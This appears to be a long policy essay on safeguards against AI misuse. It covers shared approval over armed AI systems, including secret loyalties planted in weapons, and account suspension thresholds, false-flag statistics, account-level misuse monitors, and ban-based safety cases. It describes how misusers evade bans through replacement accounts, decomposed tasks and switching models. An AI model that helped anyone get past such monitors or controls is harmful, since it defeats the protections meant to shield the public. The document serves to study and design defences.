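The first step has good support. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* cites South Korea in 2024, where various commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis. But refusal is not a reliable defence. Davidson and his co-authors count more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and note that a few battalions have sometimes been enough when other forces did not intervene. This strengthens their case in one respect, since a plotter would not need to control a fully automated army.

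The second step is a forecast, because it requires AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategic planning, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. In April 2025 the authors described this as far beyond the AI of the time, but plausible within five or ten years. According to Forethought's later article, Claude reportedly assisted with targeting during the US military engagement with Iran, but such assistance goes to human commanders, who can still refuse an order.

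The argument for the third step relies mainly on competition. An army that fears defeat by a faster rival may accept risks it would reject in peacetime, and war or the threat of it could lead armies to deploy new systems before anyone has checked them properly. The argument requires only partial automation, so it could survive a sceptic's objection that generals have strong reasons of their own not to hand their forces to machines under someone else's control. Such caution might delay partial automation without preventing it.

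A government could do most to make the fourth step false, because somebody has to decide whom the systems obey. Developers could train armed systems to refuse illegal orders. The paper favours this but argues that it is not enough. A head of state who is formally commander-in-chief has a respectable reason to demand obedience, and in a constitutional crisis the authorities may disagree about what the law is. A leader could also use AI to draft a legal justification that gets the systems to comply.

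Even if the first five steps are right, approval by several people is only one possible remedy. The paper also suggests keeping the ordinary chain of command, with each junior officer in charge of a small group of machines. A general could then direct a large force only through human subordinates, any of whom could refuse. This preserves more of the old protection than a small panel of approvers does, but makes it harder for a large force to act together. For forces that must do so, the paper proposes that several people approve orders before they take effect, with more approvers for larger changes in strategic objectives and perhaps a court that can veto unlawful orders.

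Approval rules protect against only some of the routes to power that the paper describes. They work when a leader gives orders through the official system, but not if a developer has built secret loyalties into the weapons, a hacker has taken control of them, or somebody has secretly built a private force. To prevent secret loyalties, the paper recommends acting earlier, inside AI companies. Several people should review the code used to develop a model, and models could refuse risky research unless several people sign off on it. Projects that use a lot of computing power could need more signatures, because they are more likely to produce something that outsiders cannot detect.

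The authors also want a remote off-switch for autonomous weapons. Letting one person switch off the biology assistant is fairly safe, but letting one person switch off an army is riskier. In one of their scenarios, a president hacks into the military's AI systems, disables some of them and uses the rest to impose martial law. Someone who can switch off every loyal weapon may need only a few of his own to seize power. One person should therefore be able to stop a small group of machines, but stopping most of the army should require several people's approval.

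### Objections to shared control over armed systems

A leader who appoints the approvers can appoint friends and replace anyone who refuses. The authors accept that a powerful leader could remove many of their safeguards. But they argue that some, such as the terms of a contract with an AI company, are hard for one person to remove, and that other powerful people would resist losing their share of control. They also expect many would-be usurpers to be opportunists, who would seize power if it were easy but would not dismantle a set of safeguards first.

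I think the reply works only if the leader cannot choose all the approvers. A panel of ministers whom the president can dismiss overnight adds little more than a delay and a public scandal. Judges or members of the opposition would be harder to replace. The rule also has to be hard to repeal. Forethought's later article notes that only a defence department directive governs autonomous weapons in the US, and that the government could rescind it at any time. The article suggests putting stronger rules into law through the annual military and intelligence bills, which Congress has to pass.

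Requiring several people's approval causes delay, which is a serious objection in war. If missiles are ten minutes away, a commander cannot wait for three officials to join a call, and an enemy who knows the rule may attack the officials first. Forethought's article concedes that some rules may slow the adoption of AI, and that protecting democracy "only matters if the democracy survives foreign competition".

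Requiring several people's approval is much less of a burden if they approve missions and limits in advance instead of every shot. They could authorise air defences to fire at incoming missiles for the next month, and separately require approval before any armed system operates inside the country. Forethought's suggestions include technical limits on where weapons can operate and on how much autonomous force one person can command. Davidson et al. suggest a stricter rule: fully autonomous weapons could never fire on the country's own citizens, and a human army would deal with any domestic revolt. A leader could still abuse advance permission by inventing a foreign attack, so the permission should expire and cover only particular kinds of target.

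Approvers also gain power. If an order needs unanimous consent, any one of them can leave the country undefended by refusing, or demand something in return for agreeing. The paper also raises a related danger when it discusses who should interpret an AI system's rules. A committee whose rulings every powerful AI system obeyed could itself stage a coup.

Approvers who can only accept or reject someone else's order are less dangerous than that committee, because they cannot deploy the army themselves. The voting rule determines how easily they can block an order. If three of five must approve, blocking an order also takes three. One rejection should be enough to stop an administrator's edit, but letting one person block an order would be a poor rule for national defence. A single dissenter could instead be allowed to refer a domestic order to a court before it takes effect, while an order to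 repel an invasion would go ahead on three votes.

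## Suspension after repeated abuse: thresholds and penalties

Requiring several people's approval works for a few serious commands, but nobody can approve every question that users send to a chatbot. Providers instead let most requests through, count the ones that appear to break the rules, and suspend accounts that collect too many. They rely on a count because a single flagged request is weak evidence of abuse. In the biology example, the student may set off a filter once a term by asking about viruses, whereas the persistent abuser sets it off every day.

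### The parts of a suspension rule

Suppose the biology company adopts a rule with six parts:

1. A request earns a flag when a classifier gives it a high score or a reviewer marks it. It counts even if the assistant refused, since the company wants to discourage the attempt.
2. Flags have different weights. A classifier's flag is worth one point, and a reviewer's finding that someone sought help with serious harm is worth three.
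3. The company adds up the points from a window of thirty days.
4. The threshold is three points.
5. The penalty is a day's suspension the first time, a week the next time and a month after that.
6. Flags expire after thirty days, when they leave the window. Past suspensions expire after a year, so somebody who behaves well for that long goes back to the one-day penalty.

The weights have to reflect both how sure the company is and how bad the harm would be. If they reflected only the harm, a classifier's guess about a bioweapon would count for more than a reviewer's firm finding of fraud. When the company has only weak evidence of something grave, it is better to have a person review the request than to add three points automatically.

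A fixed window also treats similar people differently, since someone with three flags in 29 days loses access and someone with three in 31 days does not. The company could avoid this by making each flag count for less as it ages. If a flag of weight *w* loses half its value every *h* days, it is worth *w* × 2^(−*t*/*h*) after *t* days. With a half-life of fourteen days, three one-point flags from today, two weeks ago and four weeks ago add up to 1.75 points, whereas three from today add up to 3. However, a score that falls over time is harder to explain in a warning than a fixed limit such as "one more flag this month".

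### Rate limits, feature limits and bans

A suspension removes access for a limited time because of what the user did. Providers also set rate limits, which cap how many requests an account may send in a given period. These apply to everyone, mainly to share out computing capacity, so a user who hits one has not done anything wrong. A provider can also slow down a particular account as a penalty, and Anthropic reserves the right to do so in its policy.

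A feature limit takes away one function and leaves the rest. For example, OpenAI may stop a user from sharing a ChatGPT conversation that contains a problematic prompt. In 2024 the company threatened to remove some users' access to a single model after they asked o1-preview about its hidden reasoning. The warning email, quoted by PC Gamer, said that they could lose access to "GPT-4o with Reasoning" after further violations. One prompt engineer got a warning in the chat after telling the model *not* to mention its "reasoning trace". Detection this unreliable might justify a feature limit, because an honest user could keep using everything else, but it would be a poor reason to close an account.

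A ban, which OpenAI calls an account closure, is permanent. OpenAI also locks accounts when it suspects that someone other than the owner has got in, and it treats these security restrictions separately from safety suspensions. The distinction affects which flags should count against a user. If a thief used the student's account to ask for something dangerous, the flags are evidence about the thief, and the company should remove them from her record when it returns the account.

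### The ladders of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all publish the penalties they may impose, but very few of the numbers a user would need to predict one. Their help pages and policies describe these steps:

| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| First notice | A warning that activity "may conflict" with its rules | A notice after Google confirms a violation | A warning when Anthropic believes prompts violate its policy |
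| Further penalties | Temporary suspension, then permanent closure | Restrictions on generative AI products, the Google account or both | Suspension or a permanent ban |
| Threshold | Continued or repeated violations | Repeated violations | Repeated violations, for a ban |
| Length of suspension | 24 hours for one kind of violation | Not stated | Not stated |

The companies differ in how sure they must be before they contact the user. OpenAI warns people about activity that may conflict with its rules, and Anthropic warns them when it believes a violation has occurred. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* provides for notices only after a violation is confirmed, but does not specify whether a person or a program confirms it. An early warning lets an honest user explain or rephrase before anything worse happens, but it also reaches more people who have done nothing wrong.

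Google has good reason to be surer before it penalises someone, because a person who misuses one of its AI products may face restrictions on a Google account that also holds their email, photographs and documents. Most people would find a week without a chatbot a nuisance, but they could miss a job offer or be locked out of their bank if they lost their email for that long.

For operators that build on its models, Anthropic instead ties warnings to thresholds of violating behaviour across the operator's entire account. The biology assistant would exceed a fixed threshold suited to one person within hours, because the false flags from its ten thousand students add up. A threshold based on the share of requests would be fairer to a large operator, but a single abuser could go unnoticed, so the operator still needs to count flags for each user.

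Anthropic can also put a whole organisation on hold because of unusual activity. Members then lose access through that organisation, even if their own accounts are in good standing.

OpenAI announced the 24-hour penalty in the table on 16 November, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). ChatGPT users who try to find child sexual abuse material will see a warning, lose the flagged conversation and lose access to ChatGPT for a day, though specialist support will stay available. Repeated violations may lead to longer restrictions and eventually to account closure or a report to the authorities. Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026) points out that ChatGPT already blocked such requests, so the suspension adds a penalty to the refusal. A day is short for conduct this serious, but OpenAI's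 *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* describes the measures as a way to interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people to help, which may explain why the company starts with a brief suspension.

Two weeks earlier, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026), OpenAI had announced that ChatGPT would be able to end chats in which someone appears to be fixating on violence, and that the company might pause an account after several such chats. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the announcement did not define the warning signs. People can dwell on violence without asking for anything forbidden, so OpenAI can suspend someone under this rule even when no single request broke a rule.

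Anthropic, by contrast, tells Claude to stay in a conversation when the user might be about to hurt someone. Fixation differs from imminent danger, so the two policies can agree in many cases, but a reviewer would struggle to tell which one a transcript shows.

### Acts that skip the ladder

OpenAI promises a warning and a chance to correct the problem only for "some policy violations". It may close an account for reasons that include child exploitation, facilitating violence, harassment, fraud and circumventing security controls. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI bans accounts that it finds have violated its policies on violent activity. For ChatGPT, OpenAI says that it typically responds with a warning or a blocked answer and that bans for "egregious behavior" are very limited.

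Child sexual abuse therefore appears both among the grounds for closure and in the rule that starts with a 24-hour pause. OpenAI says that account actions depend on the circumstances. Presumably a person who uploads an abuse image faces a harsher response than one who types a request that ChatGPT refuses, but the company does not specify which cases lead to closure and which to a pause.

Anthropic gives itself the most discretion over suspensions. Its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) let it suspend a user's access at any time without notice, and list preventing abuse as one of the urgent situations in which advance notice may not be feasible. It can also ban users for reasons unrelated to danger or repeated abuse, such as creating an account from a country where it doesn't offer the service.

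There is a simple argument for suspending a user without trying lesser penalties first when the possible harm is grave. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged user is dangerous, *H* the harm that suspending them now would prevent, and *C* the harm that a wrongful suspension would do to an honest user. Suspension does more good than harm on average when *p* is greater than *C* / (*C* + *H*). If *H* equals *C*, this threshold is 50%. If *H* is 99 times *C*, the threshold is 1%, and a single flag may be enough to reach it.

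The same argument supports a short suspension over an immediate ban. Both stop the user's next request, but a two-day suspension harms an honest user much less and gives the provider time to investigate. A ban makes sense once somebody has looked at the evidence. OpenAI investigates the most serious cases in more depth, using structured criteria to assess the risk, and may then involve the police.

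Companies may not be able to review every case at length. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), the company banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025. Reviewing each for ten minutes would have taken about 110 people working full time. A large provider could employ that many people to review bans, but not enough to review every flag, so for penalties short of a ban it has to rely on thresholds that a program can apply.

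### How often honest users reach the threshold

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand, or 0.1%, and an account that gets three flags in a window loses access. An honest user who sends 500 requests in the window will get half a false flag on average. If the mistakes are independent, the number of false flags follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of how often rare events happen. With λ for the average number of false flags, the chance of at least three is:

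1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2)

When λ is 0.5, a user who never breaks a rule has a 1.4% chance of losing access. For such a user who sends 3,000 requests, λ is 3 and the chance is 58%. The table also gives results for a classifier that makes a tenth as many mistakes, and for a threshold of five flags.

| False-flag rate | Requests per window | Average false flags | Suspended at three flags | Suspended at five flags |
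|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 500 | 0.5 | 1.4% | 0.02% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 3 | 58% | 18% |
| 0.01% | 500 | 0.05 | 0.002% | Almost none |
| 0.01% | 3,000 | 0.3 | 0.4% | 0.002% |

A 1.4% rate of wrongful suspension can mean that most suspended users are honest, because honest users far outnumber abusers. If a million users included 1,000 abusers, and each honest user sent 500 requests, the rule would wrongly suspend about 14,400 people. Even if it also caught every abuser, only about 6.5% of the suspended accounts would belong to abusers.

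With the better classifier, the rule would wrongly suspend about twenty honest people, and about 98% of those suspended would be abusers. A tenfold fall in false flags reduces wrongful suspensions about seven hundredfold, because an honest user has to be falsely flagged three times to be suspended. Raising the threshold to five flags would help nearly as much for people who send 500 requests, but it would also give every abuser two more attempts.

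Some evidence suggests that classifiers can improve this much in practice, at least for images. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI estimated its new detector of child abuse material would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly as many abusive ones. If 20 of every 100 images that the old tool flagged were abusive, the new one would flag 52, including 20 abusive ones, so false flags would fall from 80 to 32. If a text classifier improved in the same proportion, the honest user's chance of suspension would fall from 1.4% to about 0.1%.

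Flags also have to expire, because otherwise almost every regular user would eventually lose access. If flags are counted over a calendar month, a user who sends 500 requests a month has about a 16% chance of at least one wrongful suspension in a year. If flags never expired, that user would send 6,000 requests by the end of the year, expect six false flags, and have a 94% chance of collecting at least three.

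In practice, false flags also come in bursts, which the Poisson model doesn't account for. A student whose harmless question gets blocked will naturally reword it. Suppose she rewords each blocked question twice, and each new version has a 50% chance of another false flag. Her chance of reaching three flags then rises from 1.4% to about 16%. The company can prevent this by counting at most one flag per conversation. OpenAI's violence rule does this by counting chats that ChatGPT ended rather than individual messages. But an abuser can also make many attempts within one conversation, so the company might still add a point when a reviewer finds that the attempts were deliberate.

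### Why errors fall on nurses, novelists and security staff

False-flag rates differ widely between people, which an average does not show. Classifiers learn which words and subjects tend to accompany misuse, and people in some honest jobs use the same words every day. A nurse asks which dose of a painkiller would kill a patient because she has to stay below it. A crime novelist asks how long a poison takes to act, and a security analyst pastes in malicious code to find out what it did to her employer's computers.

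Suppose 2% of honest users do work of this kind and the classifier wrongly flags 2% of their requests, but only 0.06% of everyone else's. The average false-flag rate is still about 0.1%. Over 500 requests, however, each of these specialists would receive ten false flags on average, and the three-flag rule would suspend 99.7% of them. Although they are only 2% of honest users, they would account for about 85% of wrongful suspensions. Raising the threshold to five would hardly help them, because 97% would still reach it.

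Moderators have the same problem, since instructions for removing abuse have to describe it. In a forum post, *Banned for "Child Sexual Exploitation" (False Positive)*, a developer suspected that OpenAI had suspended his account because of a chat-moderation bot he had connected to it. The bot's instructions specified which messages to delete. The suspension email referred to an earlier warning, which he could not find in his inbox. OpenAI may have had another reason, and nobody has confirmed his version of events.

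Improving the classifier's average performance will not solve this problem unless it also improves for these users. A provider can measure the false-flag rate separately for medical, literary and security requests, and set the threshold by the highest of the three. It can also ask these users to verify their occupation, as Anthropic and OpenAI already do for security specialists, and then allow for more flags from them. But a nurse on a free account is unlikely to apply for special access, and she may not know she needs it until she has lost her account.

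### Judging a user's requests together

Counting flagged requests does not catch misuse made up of requests that each look innocent. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) cites a threat report about people who used language models to win remote jobs under false identities. They asked for help with cover letters and interview questions, as honest applicants do. One cover letter is no cause for concern, but one account requesting letters for six names with the same work history probably is. Account-level monitoring looks for such patterns.

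Companies already do something similar to shape a model's answers. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) announced updates to help ChatGPT notice risk that emerges over time from subtle or changing cues. Suspending a user requires stronger evidence than making a model answer more carefully, because a mistaken suspension harms the user more.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows how the evidence accumulates. If 1,000 of a million users are abusers, the odds that a given user is an abuser start at 1 to 999. If an abuser is four times as likely as an honest user to send a suspicious request, each such request multiplies those odds by four. The probability that the user is an abuser is about 6% after three suspicious requests, 51% after five and 80% after six. Harmless requests lower the odds slightly.

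The multiplication is valid only if each request is new evidence. Once the nurse has asked about one dangerous dose, she is likely to ask about others, so further questions reveal little about her intentions. A monitor that multiplied the odds by four each time would estimate an 80% probability of abuse after six ordinary questions from her. It should therefore check whether an innocent explanation, such as a nursing job, could explain all the requests.

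Brown and colleagues built and tested a monitor that reads the suspicious requests together. Their paper is a revised version of *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*. The monitor has four steps:

1. A classifier scores every request that a user sends, in any conversation. The researchers used Llama Guard, an open-weight safety classifier from Meta, after further training on examples of the misuse they wanted to catch.
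2. The system keeps a list of up to thirty of that user's most suspicious requests, however old they are.
3. When a new request arrives, a language model reads the list from the most to the least suspicious and labels the user harmful or benign.
4. If the label is harmful, the system denies the user's later requests.

A simpler monitor could check only the user's latest requests, but it would miss anything older. Keeping the most suspicious requests avoids this, and the system only has to store a short list and make one extra call to a model. But a request from two years ago stays on the list until there are thirty worse ones, so a provider that wanted to disregard old conduct would have to add a time limit.

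The researchers simulated users with between 10 and 400 earlier requests each. They scored each monitor by its AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen harmful user as more suspicious than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1. Llama-3-70B, a larger model from Meta, scored 0.71 when it judged requests one by one and 0.86 when it read each user's requests together. The specially trained Llama Guard improved only from 0.76 to 0.79. The researchers found that stronger models generally gained more from reading the requests together.

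An AUC of 0.86 is a clear improvement but far too low for automatic suspensions. A monitor with that score might catch 70% of abusers while wrongly flagging 15% of honest users. Among the million users, it would flag 700 abusers and about 150,000 honest people, so fewer than one in 200 flagged users would be an abuser. The false-positive rate of every classifier tested also rose significantly when harmful requests made up a small part of a user's activity.

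The test was probably harder than ordinary use in one way, because the harmless requests used to train and test the classifier came from a set of questions about hazardous biology and hacking that models still answer. The simulated honest users may therefore have resembled the virologist more than the average student. The test was easier in another way, because the monitor could link all of a user's requests to one person. For now, such a monitor seems most useful for choosing which accounts a reviewer should read first.

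### Europe's rule for platforms and China's rule for generative AI

Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act is the most detailed legal model for a suspension rule. It requires online platforms to suspend people who frequently provide manifestly illegal content. According to the Act's introductory text, content is manifestly illegal when a layperson can tell that it is illegal without any real analysis. The platform must warn the person first, and the suspension must last for a reasonable period. The article also requires platforms to temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones.

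The platform has to decide each case separately and weigh at least four factors:

- how many illegal items the person provided in a given time
- what proportion of everything they provided this was
- how grave the misuse was, including its consequences
- what the person intended, where the platform can tell

It must also publish its policy, with examples of the facts it considers when it judges misuse and sets the length of a suspension.

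These factors would correct several of the errors in the three-flag rule. A classifier with a 0.1% false-flag rate would flag an honest person about three times in 3,000 requests, whereas three flags in thirty requests are very unlikely to be chance. A rule that considers the proportion of flagged requests can distinguish these cases. Considering intention would protect the nurse and the novelist, if somebody reads enough of the conversation to work out what they intended. Proportion alone would be too lenient on heavy users, since an abuser with thousands of ordinary requests would look almost innocent, so the Act is right to require both the absolute number and the proportion.

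Most chatbot conversations fall outside Article 23, which covers services that store information at a user's request and disseminate it to the public. When the student asks the biology assistant a question, only she sees the answer. A chatbot that searches the web may fall under the Act's separate rules for search engines, but Article 23 does not apply to search engines. Article 23 also exempts most small companies.

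Article 23 can apply where people publish what an AI makes, for instance in a public feed of generated images. It also covers social networks, so X may have to suspend a user who keeps posting illegal pictures made with Grok. It is less clear who provides the content when a user asks Grok for a picture and Grok posts it publicly in reply, because the user requested it but xAI's system made and posted it. Even where the article clearly applies, it requires the platform to suspend only its own service, so the person could keep using the chatbot elsewhere.

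China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply directly to chatbots and other generative AI services that companies offer to the public in mainland China. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers a user engaging in illegal activity through its service must act in line with the law and the user agreement. It can warn the user, limit functions, or suspend or end the service. It must also keep the relevant records and report the matter to the authorities.

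Article 14 lists escalating steps but does not require the provider to take them in order. It does not require repeated offences or a prior warning, sets no limit on the length of a suspension and names no factors to weigh. A provider can therefore respond quickly to a single grave request, which Article 23 makes harder for a platform. But the duty is also broad, because the measures prohibit content that incites subversion of state power, alongside material such as terrorism and pornography. A user in China who is wrongly flagged may get the account back the next day and still have a report on file with the authorities.

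## Whether suspension reduces misuse

Suspension reduces misuse only if it deters people, keeps them off the system, or makes misuse take more time than it saves. Even when a provider suspends the right people, it prevents very little if they still do what they had planned.

Deterrence affects people who could still misuse the system but decide against it. The best test would randomly assign rule-breakers a warning or a long suspension, then compare how they behave once they can offend again. Fewer flags would not be enough to show deterrence, because users who learn to word their requests more carefully also get fewer flags. To show that removing users works, a provider has to follow the person rather than the account and find out whether they came back under another name or switched to another model. To show that suspension slows misuse, it has to measure how long a banned person takes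 to get back in and how much time the AI would have saved them.

### A safety case built on lost time

The most detailed argument about suspension relies on the effort it adds to misuse. Clymer and colleagues made this argument in May 2025 in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a given setting, for an imaginary developer. Without safeguards, the developer's assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The developer has to show that, with safeguards, the assistant adds less than a set amount of expected harm, measured for instance in deaths a year.

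The safeguards include the graduated measures described earlier: suspension, warning, ban and report. An identity check supports these measures. It should make it hard for a banned novice to open another account, and should make any attempt likely to attract suspicion.

The developer's main test measures how long it takes to get past the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests, and paid testers try to get the assistant to fulfil them. Each answer scores between 0 and 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as an unprotected model's answer. The test produces a curve for each tester, relating the hours they spent to the requests they got fulfilled. The testers should be more skilled than the novices they stand in for, earn more when they succeed, and own no shares in the developer.

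Bans only add time to the testers' scores and don't close their accounts, because testers who kept losing accounts would have less time to look for weaknesses and their results would be more erratic.

A separate test measures how long it takes to get a new account. Experts adjust the result for methods that a criminal could use but the testers legally cannot. The developer has to run this test only once for each set of identity checks, and might be able to use an existing study instead.

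### What eight bans cost

Suppose the persistent abuser in the biology example needs forty forbidden answers and loses his account after every five. He then needs eight accounts. Getting them takes him 80 minutes in total if each takes ten minutes, and 16 days if each takes two days.

Whether a 16-day delay is enough depends on how much time the assistant saves him. If the project would take 60 days without AI and 20 with an unprotected assistant, the assistant saves 40 days. Eight bans that each delay him two days still leave him 24 days better off. Getting each new account would have to take five days to cancel the whole benefit.

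Clymer and colleagues' model turns such delays into an estimate of harm. Let *a* be the number of attempts in a year and *D* the damage from a successful one. Let *p*(*t*) be the chance that someone who has spent time *t* on an attempt succeeds, and let *f*(*t*) describe how long attackers keep going before they stop. The expected harm in a year is:

*a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) × *f*(*t*) d*t*

The developer calculates this for a world without the assistant and for a world with the protected assistant. The difference is the harm the assistant adds.

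Bans change the result by delaying progress. Someone who makes *Q* requests a day to an unprotected assistant completes *r* requests after *r*/*Q* days. With safeguards, he reaches the same chance of success later, by the time *E*(*r*) that he has spent getting past them:

*p*(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) with safeguards = *p*(*r*/*Q*) without safeguards

An abuser who makes two requests a day needs 20 days to make 40. Counting only the two-day bans, *E*(40) is 16 days, so he makes his 40th request on day 36 instead of day 20.

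In this example, suppose ten people a year make an attempt. Each has a 10% chance of success, but only if they complete it. Of the ten, 40% would persist for 20 days, 25% for 36 days and 10% for 60 days.

| Situation | Time an attempt takes | People who persist | Successes a year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 60 days | 10% | 0.10 | None |
| Bans, ten minutes per new account | 20 days and 80 minutes | About 40% | 0.40 | 0.30 |
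| Bans, two days per new account | 36 days | 25% | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Bans, five days per new account | 60 days | 10% | 0.10 | None |

On these invented figures, two-day accounts halve the harm that the assistant adds, while ten-minute accounts make almost no difference.

The real delay could be much shorter than 16 days, because that figure applies only if the abuser waits for each account in turn. If the waits overlap, he may lose little more than two days. Missed detections also shorten the delay. If the system fails to detect half of the forbidden answers, he gets ten from each account instead of five, so he faces four bans instead of eight and the delay is halved. A provider that doubles its ban threshold to protect honest users also halves the delay.

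### What the model assumes

The model rests on six assumptions:

1. A novice can succeed only by spending at least two weeks on an attempt.
2. The number of attempts a year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over time.
3. Each attempt is independent of the others.
4. The assistant affects the risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
5. Novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unprotected assistant.
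6. They want a fixed number of answers a day and gain nothing important from more.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of these are false, but argue that a developer can make each one conservative.

The model assumes a fixed number of attempts, so it does not count people whom suspension deters from starting. It also leaves out anyone the police stop after a report. It may understate what the ladder achieves in these respects.

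Assuming that users act independently can also understate the risk, since one person may find a way past the safeguards and share it with everybody. Clymer and colleagues simulated this case with example figures and found that risk crossed the acceptable threshold three months after such a method became public. Their hypothetical developer promises to respond within one month by improving the safeguards or restricting access, although they call that period arbitrary.

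The attacker in the model has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The argument is weaker against a company or an intelligence service, which could pay people to keep opening accounts. It is also weak where a few answers are enough to do serious harm, because someone who needs three answers will have them before a rule that bans users after five takes effect.

The safety case proposes a method for measuring the effect of bans and works through it for a hypothetical developer. Clymer and colleagues describe the calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and the paper does not measure the effect of bans at any real developer.

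### Replacement accounts in practice

A provider can count bans against a person only if it knows which accounts are theirs. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (August 2026), Sun, Zhao and colleagues found that when a harmful task is divided among identities a provider cannot link, the provider cannot reliably stop it without also blocking too many honest requests. They suggest linking identities more reliably, making each new identity harder or more expensive to obtain, or controlling how people use the answers. Identity checks can help with the first two.

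The best public evidence on how easily banned users return comes from distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese AI companies, which used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. At roughly 670 exchanges per account, even an hour spent setting up each account would have added about five seconds per exchange. The companies bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them.

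Banning thousands of accounts together also failed to stop one campaign. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that the company attributed to Alibaba. After Anthropic banned them, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July. It now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against them together, rather than ban them individually.

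When one service becomes difficult to misuse, people may turn to another. According to Anthropic, staff at the Chinese company Zhipu stopped trying to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable after its safeguards made the attempts less effective. They switched to an older Claude model and another US company's model because they judged the safeguards weaker. They left mainly because Fable's answers were protected, but a ban could have the same effect if it caused users enough trouble. The public still benefits if the substitute is less capable, but by less than Fable's misuse record alone would suggest.

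All these campaigns had money and staff, so they are weak evidence of how long a lone novice would take to return. Providers can also try to slow a banned group's return. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had banned accounts belonging to a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia, and blocked new registrations. Blocking registrations makes it harder to return, but measuring how much harder would require knowing when and how the scammers regained access to an AI model.

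### Ban counts and threat reports

Anthropic regularly publishes the number of accounts it bans. It reported 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025) and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

| Provider and period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 |
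| Anthropic, January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 |
| Anthropic, July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 |
| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 |

The nearly eightfold rise in early 2026 could reflect more abuse, better detection or simply more users. Some of the additional bans may also have been mistakes, since the share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to about 11%. Anthropic's explanation beside the 2024 figure mentions only violations of its Usage Policy, whereas the one beside the 2026 figure also mentions its terms of service and its rules on which countries it serves. A ban for using Claude in a country Anthropic doesn't serve may not have prevented any harm.

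A high count of banned accounts can be a sign that bans are failing. An abuser who keeps coming back until he has all forty answers he needs adds eight accounts to the total, whereas he would have added only one if he had given up after the first ban. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had connected more than 15,000 accounts to a single coordinated distillation campaign. The article also calls them 15,000 users, and it is easy to mistake accounts for users in any of these figures.

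Threat reports give more detail about what banned people were doing. OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Escalate, Lowering Barriers for Hackers* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, summarises Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts that it banned between March 2025 and March 2026. AI had helped less skilled attackers to write malicious software and move through the networks they broke into. This is evidence that Anthropic banned people who were doing real harm. It does not show how many attacks they later carried out without Claude, or how many similar users Anthropic never noticed. The September threat report is not a representative sample either, because Anthropic selected its most notable and novel cases.

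Estimating the harm that a ban prevented requires knowing what would have happened without it. Some bans probably prevent very little harm. In June 2026 OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* announced bans on two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. One group produced comments and cartoons blaming data centres for high electricity bills. According to The News International's *Openai bans China-linked accounts over fake electricity bill outrage* (2026), OpenAI put that campaign in the lowest category of its scale for reach, with no evidence that it had reached a real audience.

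In other cases the harmful activity depended only partly on AI. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a Russian operation in Latin America that set up a fake research centre and recruited local people, who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Much of what the centre published seems to have been the recruits' own research. OpenAI's ban removed a tool the operation used for forged leaks and other material, but the operation still had its staff. Someone planning violence may not need AI at all. OpenAI banned an account belonging to the person who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada, but the ban did not prevent the attack.

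### Experiments on social platforms

Deterrence is easier to study on social platforms, where researchers have run randomised experiments. These experiments provide evidence about how people react to warnings and penalties, but none involved misuse of an AI model.

*Short of Suspension* (Yildirim and colleagues, 2021) reports a preregistered Twitter experiment in which researchers warned users who had posted hateful language that they could lose their accounts. The warnings significantly reduced the users' hateful language for a week, and those written to seem legitimate to the recipient appeared to work best. After a month, the users had returned to their old habits, according to Salon's *Researchers have found a simple way to reduce online hate speech* (2021). The researchers sent the warnings from their own accounts, with at least a hundred followers, and suspected that more prominent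 senders would have had a larger effect. A provider's official warning might therefore work better.

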